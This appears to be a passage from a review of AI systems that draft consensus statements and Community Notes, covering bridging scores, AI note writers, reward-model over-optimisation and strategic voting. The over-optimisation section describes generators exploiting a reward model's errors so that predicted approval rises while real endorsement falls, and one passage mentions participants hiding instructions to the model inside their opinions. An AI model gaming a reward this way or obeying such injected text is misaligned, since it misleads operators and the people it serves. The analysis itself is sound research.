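Other definitions of common ground also depend on the pool of statements. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) start from approvals instead of vetoes. Each comment on a deliberation platform divides the participants into those who approve it and those who don't. A comment gets a high bridging score if, on average across these divisions, it wins approval from both sides. The score doesn't require sorting people into fixed camps. However, ten comments about the same dispute count as ten divisions, so the people who submit comments influence which disagreements count most in the score.

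### Simulated and real preferences

No real participants read or ranked the statements in the main experiment. The same model wrote the statements and simulated the voters, and each persona was prompted to look for common ground. The statements were therefore probably more conciliatory than what people would write if simply asked for their opinions.

The simulated rankings also depended on how the researchers obtained them. When they had the model score all 100 statements, the scores sometimes put the statements in almost exactly the reverse of their listed order, with a correlation of −0.99. The researchers avoided this by having the model repeatedly pick the ten most preferred and ten least preferred of the remaining statements, but this doesn't show that the rankings match those of real people with the same backgrounds.

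Chooi and colleagues also ran the voting rules on real votes, including rankings from the Habermas Machine trials, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. The rules came out in the same order as in the simulation, with the Borda count ahead of the Schulze method and plurality last, which makes it less likely that the simulation produced that order. But these elections had fixed lists of candidates and complete votes, so they didn't test whether a small sample can represent everything a generator might write. The researchers also didn't ask anyone whether a statement from the core seemed more like common ground than the one the Schulze method would have chosen.

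## Supernotes and cross-partisan ratings on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, selects short texts for a much larger and more divided public than the groups in the DeepMind trials. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they find misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. By October 2024, volunteers had written more than 1.28 million notes and given more than 78.8 million ratings. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful, and most notes don't qualify. Since 2024, researchers and X itself have built systems that use language models to write notes that are more likely to qualify.

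### How the algorithm scores a note

When Community Notes started in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Raters from one side could easily meet this threshold. Twitter replaced the rule with one that, according to its summary, requires support from people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings.

The original version of the new algorithm, set out in *Birdwatch*, predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

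$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are numbers that the algorithm infers from the pattern of ratings. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note's score is its intercept, $i_n$, which captures the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain.

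The algorithm finds all these numbers together. If $e_{un}$ is the gap between a rater's actual rating and the predicted one, it minimises

$$\sum_{u,n} e_{un}^2 \;+\; 0.15\Bigl(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Bigr) \;+\; 0.03\Bigl(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Bigr)$$

The first part measures how badly the predictions fit the ratings, and the rest penalises large values. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high intercept only if raters on both sides like it.

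A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and each rater has a viewpoint factor of either −0.8 or +0.8. With these values fixed, the formula gives three notes with ten ratings each the following results:

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note's factor | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful, 5 from each side | 100% | 0 | 0.79 |
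| 10 helpful, all from the + side | 100% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 5 helpful from the + side, 5 not helpful from the − side | 50% | 0.62 | 0.30 |

In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so only the first note qualifies. The second has the same number of helpful ratings, but the algorithm attributes most of them to viewpoint. It scores below the note that one side rejected because the model predicts from its one-sided support that the other side would object strongly. Notes at or below −0.08 were labeled "not helpful", and those in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

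The 2022 algorithm also removed some raters and then ran the calculation again. Raters stayed in only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the labels notes received in the first run. This rule and a filter on people who had written poor notes together removed about half of the raters and ratings. The rule kept out careless raters, but it could also exclude people who consistently disagreed with the outcome.

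*Birdwatch* reports surveys of Twitter users that tested whether the new rule selects better notes. People who saw notes chosen by algorithms of this type were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes that met the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The researchers used this survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a later survey with new notes, including some that scored too low for display, the reduction was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found these notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did, so the algorithm can select a note that appeals much more to one party than the other.

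Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch and found that the estimated positions of both became less polarised. This is consistent with people adapting to the new incentive by writing less partisan notes. However, the positions are the algorithm's own estimates, and a comparison over time can't rule out other changes on the platform as the cause.

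### Notes that never appear

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the system, cites a finding that no note reached helpful status on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note. It also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), also cited in the review, attribute such results to the scoring rule, which makes an accurate note less likely to reach helpful status the more polarising its subject is.

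If one side rates an accurate correction as unhelpful because it dislikes the conclusion, the Community Notes formula attributes the split to a difference of viewpoint and gives the note a low intercept. The formula has no separate measure of accuracy that could outweigh the split.

But notes can also stay hidden for reasons other than disagreement. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 election, yet only about 13% of the notes were about the election. Many notes also get too few ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note now needs about ten ratings to become "helpful", and that 54% of the notes still waiting for a result have fewer.

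Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, also give figures that mostly exclude this problem. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% are "helpful" and 9.0% "not helpful". The remaining four fifths have at least ten ratings but no agreement either way. Some are probably accurate notes on divisive subjects and others may be mediocre, but the status labels don't distinguish between the two.

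Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a successful note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

### Supernotes

Supernotes, a system from 2024, is designed for posts where none of the proposed notes has won enough support. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes many new candidates that combine their information. In one published example, the system merged three notes on the same post, all of which needed more ratings, into a single text.

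A second model, trained on millions of past Community Notes ratings, then predicts how individual raters would judge each candidate. The system applies this model to a simulated jury of raters with varied viewpoints and selects the candidate with the broadest predicted support. DeepMind's 2022 model follows the same sequence, but it bases its predictions on opinions people have written about the question rather than on their past ratings of notes. The Community Notes system can therefore predict how raters would judge a note on a subject they have never discussed.

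In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time and rated it more helpful, clearer and less argumentative. In a follow-up experiment, participants found Supernotes more helpful than plain summaries by a language model. This second result matters more for the reward model because it suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from fluent writing or from combining information from several notes.

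As Miller and colleagues point out, the test took place offline with recruited participants. It therefore doesn't show how many Supernotes would have passed the real algorithm, whose raters choose what to rate and often have strong views about the post. The method also needs notes that people have already written, so it can't shorten the wait for a first draft or help with posts that nobody has annotated.

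### AI writers on the live platform

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to run AI writers that propose notes. These notes are labeled as AI-written. Human contributors still rate them, and the usual scoring algorithm decides whether they appear.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The researchers did not train either model on ratings. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

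A smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes reached the public (13.1% against 18.0%), but the comparison put the AI notes at a disadvantage. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Notes with few ratings score lower because the penalty shrinks their intercepts more strongly towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

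The individual ratings show who preferred the AI notes. Li and Bakker coded "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, and estimated how the AI notes' advantage varies with a rater's viewpoint factor $f$. In their data, negative factors correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right:

$$\text{advantage} = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The AI note is ahead by about 0.10 for raters in the centre and at $f = -0.5$, but by only 0.01 at $f = +0.5$. Beyond about +0.55, the human notes are ahead according to the equation. The AI notes had a higher average in each of the paper's three groups (left, neutral and right), which the paper describes as an advantage across the political spectrum, but their lead among right-leaning raters was very small. That small lead matters under a bridging rule because extra approval from one side does little to raise a note's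 intercept.

Contributors who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71% of comparisons. They preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the rest, well below the 75.2% for Supernotes. The two figures come from different systems and different kinds of comparison, so the gap doesn't show which system writes better notes. But it is a reason not to assume that a preference measured offline will be as strong on the platform.

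Raters found the AI notes less biased and better sourced than human notes, but more often tagged them as not needed (36.6% against 25.7%). Li and Bakker explain that the AI writer sometimes corrected jokes, satire or personal opinions as if they were factual claims.

### Revising notes with raters' suggestions

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its language model Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. The procedure resembles the critique round of the Habermas Machine, but contributors can join or leave at any point. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May.

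Revisions significantly raised the score of a collaborative note between its first and final versions, and notes that went through more versions improved more. Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human ones. Too few people took part for most collaborative notes to succeed, however good they were. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, about half the number it effectively needs to be displayed, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

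The people who took part were more polarised than other raters, and suggestions from those with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller improvements. The model incorporated 37.7% of criticisms of a note's sources but only 1.2% of value judgments. This is mostly sensible for a fact-check, but a model that revised consensus statements on policy questions in the same way would discard much of what people wanted to say.

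### A writer trained on past verdicts

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which would train a model to write notes that earn high predicted scores. It suggested also rewarding new styles and ways of framing an issue, so that the model would discover better notes as well as imitating those that people already like.

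Miller and colleagues have since deployed Community Writer, a writer trained on community feedback. It uses two models, the general-purpose Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training on what contributors have found helpful. The published description of CN Grok does not mention a reward for novelty.

The system draws up to three candidates from each model, and a small classifier picks the best one by checking whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Further filters try to predict whether the note will reach helpful status. One is another version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, and another compares the candidate with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Supernotes simulates a jury, whereas these filters predict only the final status and real raters make the individual judgments.

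After submission, the system checks the incoming ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed. It can do so after as few as three ratings. The selection is severe at every stage, as the figures for the largest feed of candidate posts in June 2026 show:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts which posts can get a helpful note | 116,649 |
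| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Note shown to the public | 946 |

Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. By September 2026, the daily number of displayed notes was 86% higher than before AI writers arrived. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, AI wrote every proposed note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors saw no need for an alternative. It could also mean that people stop writing notes when AI has usually proposed one already.

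These are the operator's own figures, and they measure success by status, ratings and views, with no independent check of accuracy. The writer learns from raters' verdicts, its filters predict those verdicts, and the evaluation counts them. If raters across the spectrum tend to approve of a certain tone or certain sources, the writer will learn to supply them, whether or not they make a note more accurate.

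The platform also gives AI writers a reason to avoid divisive posts. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that become "helpful" minus the share that become "not helpful". A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A developer can raise this rate by writing better notes or by skipping posts on which people are unlikely to agree. The Community Writer's post filter skips such posts. Filtering reduced the largest feed's coverage of posts on which a human note had succeeded from 73.4% to 55.8%. The filter therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed where agreement across viewpoints had proved possible.

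## What happens when predicted endorsement is optimised too hard

DeepMind's rerankers, the slate procedures and the AI writers on X all look for texts that score well under a model of people's reactions. A harder search finds higher scores, but the scores are only predictions. Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard against them that the score keeps rising while real endorsement stalls or falls. (If people really do endorse a statement because it is too vague to object to, the prediction is correct, and the problem is a different one.)

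### How selection inflates a score

Suppose that a reward model's scores for a batch of drafts correlate at 0.5 with the group's real endorsement, and that both follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will then be, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score. Its real endorsement will be only half as far above average:

$$E[\text{real lead} \mid \text{predicted lead} = z] = \rho z$$

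Here $\rho$ is the correlation, and both leads are in standard deviations. A draft ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model happened to overrate it, and only its quality affects how people rate it.

| Number of drafts | Predicted lead of the winner | Real lead, correlation 0.5 | Real lead, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
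| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

When predicted and actual endorsement have a correlation of 0.5, going from 16 drafts to 1,000 adds about 1.5 standard deviations to the chosen draft's predicted lead over the average draft, but only 0.74 to its actual lead. Improving the reward model can help more than generating more drafts, since choosing from 16 drafts at a correlation of 0.8 gives a larger actual lead than choosing from 100 at 0.5.

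If ratings average 4.5 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, an operator who trusts the reward model's scores will expect the best of 16 drafts to get about 6.3, but the group will give it about 5.4. An operator who knows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings can correct the forecast by multiplying the draft's predicted lead over the average by that correlation, though this doesn't change which draft ranks first.

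More selection never does harm in this model, but any selection with an imperfect score produces a gap between predicted and actual ratings. Such a gap is therefore not enough to show that a search has gone too far.

### How real endorsement can fall

Real endorsement falls only if the highest-scoring drafts are ones that people like less. That requires a systematic error, in which the reward model consistently overrates a type of text that the search can produce. Random errors like those in the table don't cause it.

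Such errors are likely because a reward model learns from a limited range of texts. The 2022 model trained on ratings of statements that Chinchilla wrote, first with prompting alone and then after one round of fine-tuning. In those statements, repeating members' own phrases may often have accompanied a careful compromise, so the model may have learned to reward the phrases themselves. If the early generators rarely wrote a text that quoted every member but settled nothing, the model would have learned little about how people react to one. Replacing Chinchilla with a 2026 model would create a similar problem, even if the new generator wrote only a few drafts, because the reward model would have to score texts unlike those it trained on.

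Suppose that one draft in 100 is of this kind. The reward model scores it 5 standard deviations above the mean, but its real endorsement is 1 standard deviation below the mean. For all other drafts, predicted and real endorsement still have a correlation of 0.5. At least one such draft appears in about 15% of batches of 16, 63% of batches of 100 and nearly every batch of 1,000, and it wins whenever it appears. As the batch grows from 16 to 100 to 1,000 drafts, the winner's predicted score rises on average, but its average real endorsement falls from 0.60 standard deviations above the mean to 0.18 below it and then to 1.00 below it.

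Training the generator on the scores is riskier still. If a type of draft that appeared once in 100 attempts gets a very high reward each time, training makes it more common, and the generator may end up writing little else.

### The hardest person to satisfy

The rule for combining scores determines which errors matter most. Suppose that four members of a group would rate every draft 6 and the fifth would rate every draft 2, so the drafts are equally good. Each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 16 drafts, a rule that maximises the minimum score picks the draft with the largest overestimate for the fifth member, and its predicted minimum is about 3.8, or 1.8 points too high. If the rule maximises the mean instead, the five errors partly cancel, and the winner's predicted mean is only about 0.8 points too high.

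The lowest predicted score for a single draft tends to be an underestimate. Searching over many drafts has the opposite effect for a hard-to-please member, because it favours drafts for which the model overestimates that person's endorsement. This member may also be the hardest to predict, since the training data contains few opinions like theirs. An egalitarian rule would then base its choice on the least reliable predictions, and the operator might believe that the statement had won over a dissenter who still rejects it.

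Averaging the predicted scores is safer only if their errors are independent. A single reward model predicts every member's score, so it may overrate the same phrase for all five, and averaging doesn't remove that error. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which limit the effect of a large error about one person because it can change only that person's ballot. But a draft that the model overrates for everybody still wins all five ballots.

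### Why DeepMind reranked a small sample

Bakker and colleagues chose reranking over reinforcement learning because it was flexible and earlier work had found it at least as effective. The choice also limited the risk of over-optimisation, though that was not one of their reasons.

They compare their fine-tuning to expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model trains on its own samples after a filter has removed the bad ones. However, their filter used people's quality ratings instead of predicted endorsement, so the reward model's mistakes could affect the generator's training only by changing which drafts people were asked to rate. Tessler and colleagues kept this arrangement in the Habermas Machine.

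Researchers usually measure how far selection or training moves a generator from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the generator's output hasn't changed. If the drafts are all different, keeping the best of $N$ gives a divergence of

$$K = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.84 for 16 drafts and 5.91 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in ceiling.

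Selecting among 16 drafts still improved real endorsement. On topics like those in the training data, reranking raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% (log-odds estimate 0.12, standard error 0.047), compared with roughly 30% on unfamiliar topics. Bakker and colleagues did not test larger batches with human raters, so nobody knows at what batch size the improvement would have stopped.

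### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have trained a consensus generator on predicted endorsement and then compared the predictions with ratings from the group's own members. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) comes close. It applies reinforcement learning to a model that writes consensus statements, but the aim is to make the model resist participants who hide instructions in their opinions, and it rewards outputs for qualities such as correct format and matching the majority's position. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposes a reward based on predicted endorsement, a note's expected intercept calculated from simulated ratings, but reports no experiment.

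X's Community Writer is the closest deployed example, because it includes a model trained on Community Notes data, and real contributors rate its notes. But the share of its notes that succeed doesn't show how much its filters overestimate contributors' approval. Miller and colleagues point out that a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can be shown, so a good note can fail because too few people rated it.

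For consensus statements, the best available evidence comes from language models. When Blair and Larson selected drafts for the worst-off member, they measured the winners' perplexity with Gemma, which had also written the drafts, and with Llama as an outside check. Choosing from five drafts instead of one reduced perplexity by 48% under Gemma and 36% under Llama. Increasing the number from five to 20 reduced it by another 29% under Gemma, but only 5% under Llama. One would expect this if later gains came increasingly from quirks of the scoring model. The evidence is weak, because the test covered only five questions and the results varied widely. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, also ranked the best of 50 drafts above the best of five, so there was no clear sign that quality fell.

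Blair and Larson's token-by-token search did worse when they doubled the number of partial texts it kept from four to eight. The average of GPT-4.1's worst rankings worsened from 2.80 to 3.93. Over-optimisation would have improved Gemma's perplexity while worsening the ranking, but perplexity also worsened, rising from 7.84 to 12.56. The wider search was therefore failing to find texts that scored well. Blair and Larson suggest that it discarded promising texts too early.

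Research on reward models in general gives a clearer picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the pattern for later experiments. Measuring the effect with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in their place. They trained other reward models on its judgments, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. Over-optimisation occurred with both reinforcement learning and reranking. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

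$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{K}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. A larger $\beta$ makes the peak occur at a smaller $d$.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the generator directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, with quality, as judged by GPT-4, following the same kind of curve. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and drift but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. This is a plausible risk for consensus systems too, since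 length affected how participants in the Habermas Machine trials rated statements.

The most recent study adds the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among candidates with normally distributed true rewards, using a limited set of comparisons. They prove that the expected gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

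where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all candidates that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further drift from the original generator doesn't raise the limit, so the amount of data determines how much optimisation is worthwhile.

An experiment testing this used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of that model's comparisons. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for both reranking and policy tilting, which reweights the original generator's outputs according to their scores.

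The 2022 consensus model had 10,434 comparisons. If all of them were relevant to every question ($p = 1$), the logarithm would be about 9.9. If only one candidate in 1,000 were relevant, it would be about 3.1, which is roughly the divergence from choosing the best of 60 drafts. Nobody has measured $p$ for consensus statements, so these figures don't give a safe batch size. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 11% in the first case and 32% in the second.

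### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to collect new ratings whenever the generator or the selection changes. In their second round, Bakker and colleagues had new participants rate drafts that the first reward model had picked from batches of 16, and used those ratings to train the improved model. This round supplied 3,795 of the 10,434 pairs. The team stopped there partly because of the cost, which was about £46,000 for the whole study, with participants paid an average of £15 an hour.

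Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign of over-optimisation, because a reward model can stay accurate on ordinary drafts while overrating the few it scores highest. A better check is to have people rate each top-scoring draft alongside a random draft from the same batch. If the gap between the two drafts' predicted endorsement grows from round to round but the gap between their human ratings doesn't, the search is exploiting the model's errors.

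An ensemble can reduce some of these errors without new ratings. The operator trains several reward models and uses their lowest score for each person and draft, or subtracts a penalty when their scores differ. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. With five reward models, a group of five and 16 drafts, the system computes 400 scores instead of 80, which is practical with small models.

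A cautious rule may also reject an original compromise, or one written for somebody with an unusual view, because models tend to disagree most about unfamiliar texts. Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they trained on the same ratings. Their scores then agree closely, so only human ratings reveal the error.

During reinforcement learning, developers can limit drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

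$$\text{objective} = E[\text{score}] - \lambda K$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the generator closer to its original behaviour. The penalty is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the original generator produced a text once in 100 attempts, always writing that text requires a divergence of 4.6, whether it is a trick or an excellent compromise. Even a tight limit on divergence doesn't rule out the trick. With the same divergence as choosing the best of 16 drafts, a trained generator could write the overrated kind of draft from the earlier example about 55% of the time, compared with 15% under reranking. Developers therefore need people to rate samples from several stages of training, and should stop training when those ratings level off, even if the predicted score is still rising.

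A final human vote lets group members reject a statement that the reward model overrated, even if no one knows why it was overrated. This takes members' time, as the 2022 study allowed about a minute to rate each statement. The vote also helps only if the options include a better statement, and in the Habermas Machine the same reward model selects all the options.

Adding an unselected draft to the ballot would give members an alternative and also test the reward model. If selection made no difference, one random draft among five statements would win about a fifth of the votes over many groups. A larger share would mean that selection was doing harm.

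Community Notes has a continuous version of this vote, because contributors' ratings decide which notes appear. An AI writer whose notes do badly gets a smaller daily quota, and it can use the larger feeds only if no more than 10% of its notes end up "not helpful". Volunteers have to read and rate the notes that fail. X can leave a post without a note if none is good enough, but a group that needs a joint statement has to write another.

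## Misreporting opinions to sway the result

Even an accurate reward model can select the wrong statement if people give it false opinions. Someone who would accept a partial ban on cars might claim to want a total one, hoping the system will settle halfway between that claim and what the others want.

### Where a participant can act

A Habermas Machine session gives each member several chances to misreport.

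| What the member supplies | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Written opinion | The drafts, and the member's predicted ranking of them |
| Critique | The revised drafts, and the member's predicted ranking of those |
| Ranking of the finalists | Which finalist wins the round |
| Choice between the initial and revised statements | Which of the two the group ends up with |

Misreporting an opinion can affect more of the process than misreporting anything else, because both the generator and the reward model take opinions as input in both rounds. A false ranking can only change which of the existing statements is chosen.

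The final choice has only two options, so voting for the one you like less can't help you. But a member who expects this choice has a reason to misreport earlier. Someone happy with the initial statement can write a misleading critique so that the revision turns out worse and loses.

The 2022 model and PROSE offer fewer opportunities to sway the result because they work from text alone, so nobody's vote affects it. A participant can also hide instructions to the language model in an opinion, and Gudiño-Rosero trained a model to resist this attack. But a plausible opinion that its writer doesn't hold can still mislead a model that ignores such instructions.

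### Exaggerating scores

Suppose that three people score two statements directly, from 1 to 7. Person 1 slightly prefers B and decides to exaggerate.

| | A, honest | B, honest | A, after the lie | B, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| Minimum | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With honest scores, A has the higher mean and the higher minimum. After the lie, B is higher on both. Under the minimum rule, the low score for A is enough to make B win. Raising the score for B to 7 has no effect, because Person 2's score of 4 is still the lowest for B.

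Person 2 prefers A and could respond by scoring A 7 and B 1. The totals would then be 13 each, and both minimums would be 1. If everybody uses only the ends of the scale, the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, which was the reason for collecting scores instead of rankings.

How far people exaggerate depends partly on what a lie costs them. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people who report numerical opinions to a platform across several settings. They want the platform's consensus to be close to their own view, but they pay a cost that grows with the square of the gap between what they say and what they think. In a simplified version with one setting, where the consensus $y$ is the mean of $n$ reports, a person with true view $\theta_i$ chooses the report $x_i$ that minimises

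$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\theta_i)^2+\tfrac{c}{2}(x_i-\theta_i)^2.$$

Here $c$ sets how costly lying is. The best report is

$$x_i=\theta_i+\frac{\theta_i-y}{nc},$$

so people overstate their view in the direction away from the consensus, and they overstate it more when the consensus is further from what they want.

For example, five residents propose a monthly charge for a service. Four want £4 and one wants £9, so the mean of their honest proposals is £5. If $c$ is 0.1 and only the resident who wants £9 misreports, they ask for about £14.70 and the mean rises to £6.14. If all five misreport with the same $c$, that resident asks for £17, the others ask for £2, and the mean is £5 again. The exaggerations cancel, but the reports no longer show what anybody wants. When some people find lying easier than others, the exaggerations don't generally cancel, and the more honest participants lose influence.

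In the model, the penalties for misreporting include damage to one's reputation and the risk of being contradicted by one's own record. Habermas Machine participants write in private. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that this may make people more open about their true feelings, since nobody needs to know whose view it is. But privacy also makes it less risky to lie strategically.

### False rankings

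Rankings prevent this kind of exaggeration, because Person 1 in the first example ranks B above A no matter how strongly they claim to prefer it. But people can still misreport the order.

In the nine ballots that illustrated the Schulze method earlier, four people rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B. The method elects A, the last choice of the two people who rank B first. If they both report C, B, A instead, C is first on five ballots and wins, a result they prefer to A winning. If only one of them does so, A and C tie.

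In a group of five, one member can change the result by misreporting their ranking. If two members rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and two rank C, A, B, then A and C tie for first place. The member who ranks B first can make C the outright winner by reporting C, B, A.

These examples start from a cycle, but false ballots can also create one. In the next example, A beats both other statements head to head if everyone votes honestly.

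| Number of people | Honest ranking | B's supporters misreport | A's supporters also misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B, A, C | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| **Winner** | A | B | C |

If B's supporters rank A last, C appears to beat A by 6 to 3. This creates a cycle, and the Schulze method elects B because A's 5 to 4 win over B is the narrowest in the cycle. If A's supporters also rank B last, C beats both A and B and wins, although seven of the nine people honestly rank C last.

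Some false ballots do less harm than this. In the earlier nine-ballot example, five people honestly prefer C to A, so the lie replaces one defensible winner with another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that strategic voting can sometimes encourage coalitions and consensus, but its effects are hard to predict in such a complex system.

Slates are open to free-riding, in which someone hides their support for a statement that will be chosen anyway. In the example of six residents and two statements, Fish and colleagues' procedure picked A, which closes the town centre to all cars, and B, which closes it with exemptions. Suppose Person 1, whose true ratings are 6 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, reports 0 for A. The procedure still picks A but matches it to Persons 2, 3 and 4. Person 1 remains unmatched with Persons 5 and 6, so the procedure next picks C, the vague statement about a safe and pleasant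 centre, because it is the only one that all three rate above 1. Person 1 gets a slate of A and C instead of A and B, and Persons 5 and 6 lose the exemptions they wanted.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

No voting rule removes the problem entirely. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that select one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule, unless one particular voter always decides the result, somebody can do better by submitting a false ranking for some sets of preferences.

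The theorem is about ballots, but it also applies to written opinions. Suppose that a mediator used no randomness and that each person had a text that was best for them to submit whatever the others wrote. An operator could then ask people to rank the possible statements and submit each person's best text automatically. This would be a voting rule in which nobody could gain from giving a false ranking, which the theorem rules out, again assuming at least three possible results and no dictator.

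The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that, under the rules it covers, an opportunity to manipulate the result exists for some set of preferences. It doesn't show that manipulation is common, that people will notice their opportunities, or that the group will be worse off if they take them. The theorem also assumes that people can have any preferences, and its conclusion can fail when preferences are restricted. For example, if each person has an ideal point on a line and prefers options closer to it, a rule that selects the middle person's point gives nobody a reason to lie.

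The theorem in this form doesn't cover rules that use chance. If a group drew one member at random and adopted that person's favourite statement, nobody would gain by misreporting, although the result might please only one person. The Habermas Machine also uses chance, because its generator samples the drafts, but this doesn't give the same protection, since the Schulze method still combines members' rankings of a fixed set of finalists.

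### How well the Habermas Machine resists strategy

The developers chose the Schulze method partly because it is robust to strategic voting, although the main text of their article mentions only its independence of clones. That property protects against near-copies of a statement, but it doesn't stop people from submitting false rankings.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues are right that rankings limit the effect of overstatement, but the examples show that voters can lie in other ways. Schulze also shows that his method is monotonic, meaning that moving a statement up a ballot can't turn it from a winner into a loser. A voter who wants to help a statement can therefore put it first. The order of the others still matters, as B's supporters found when they moved A to last place.

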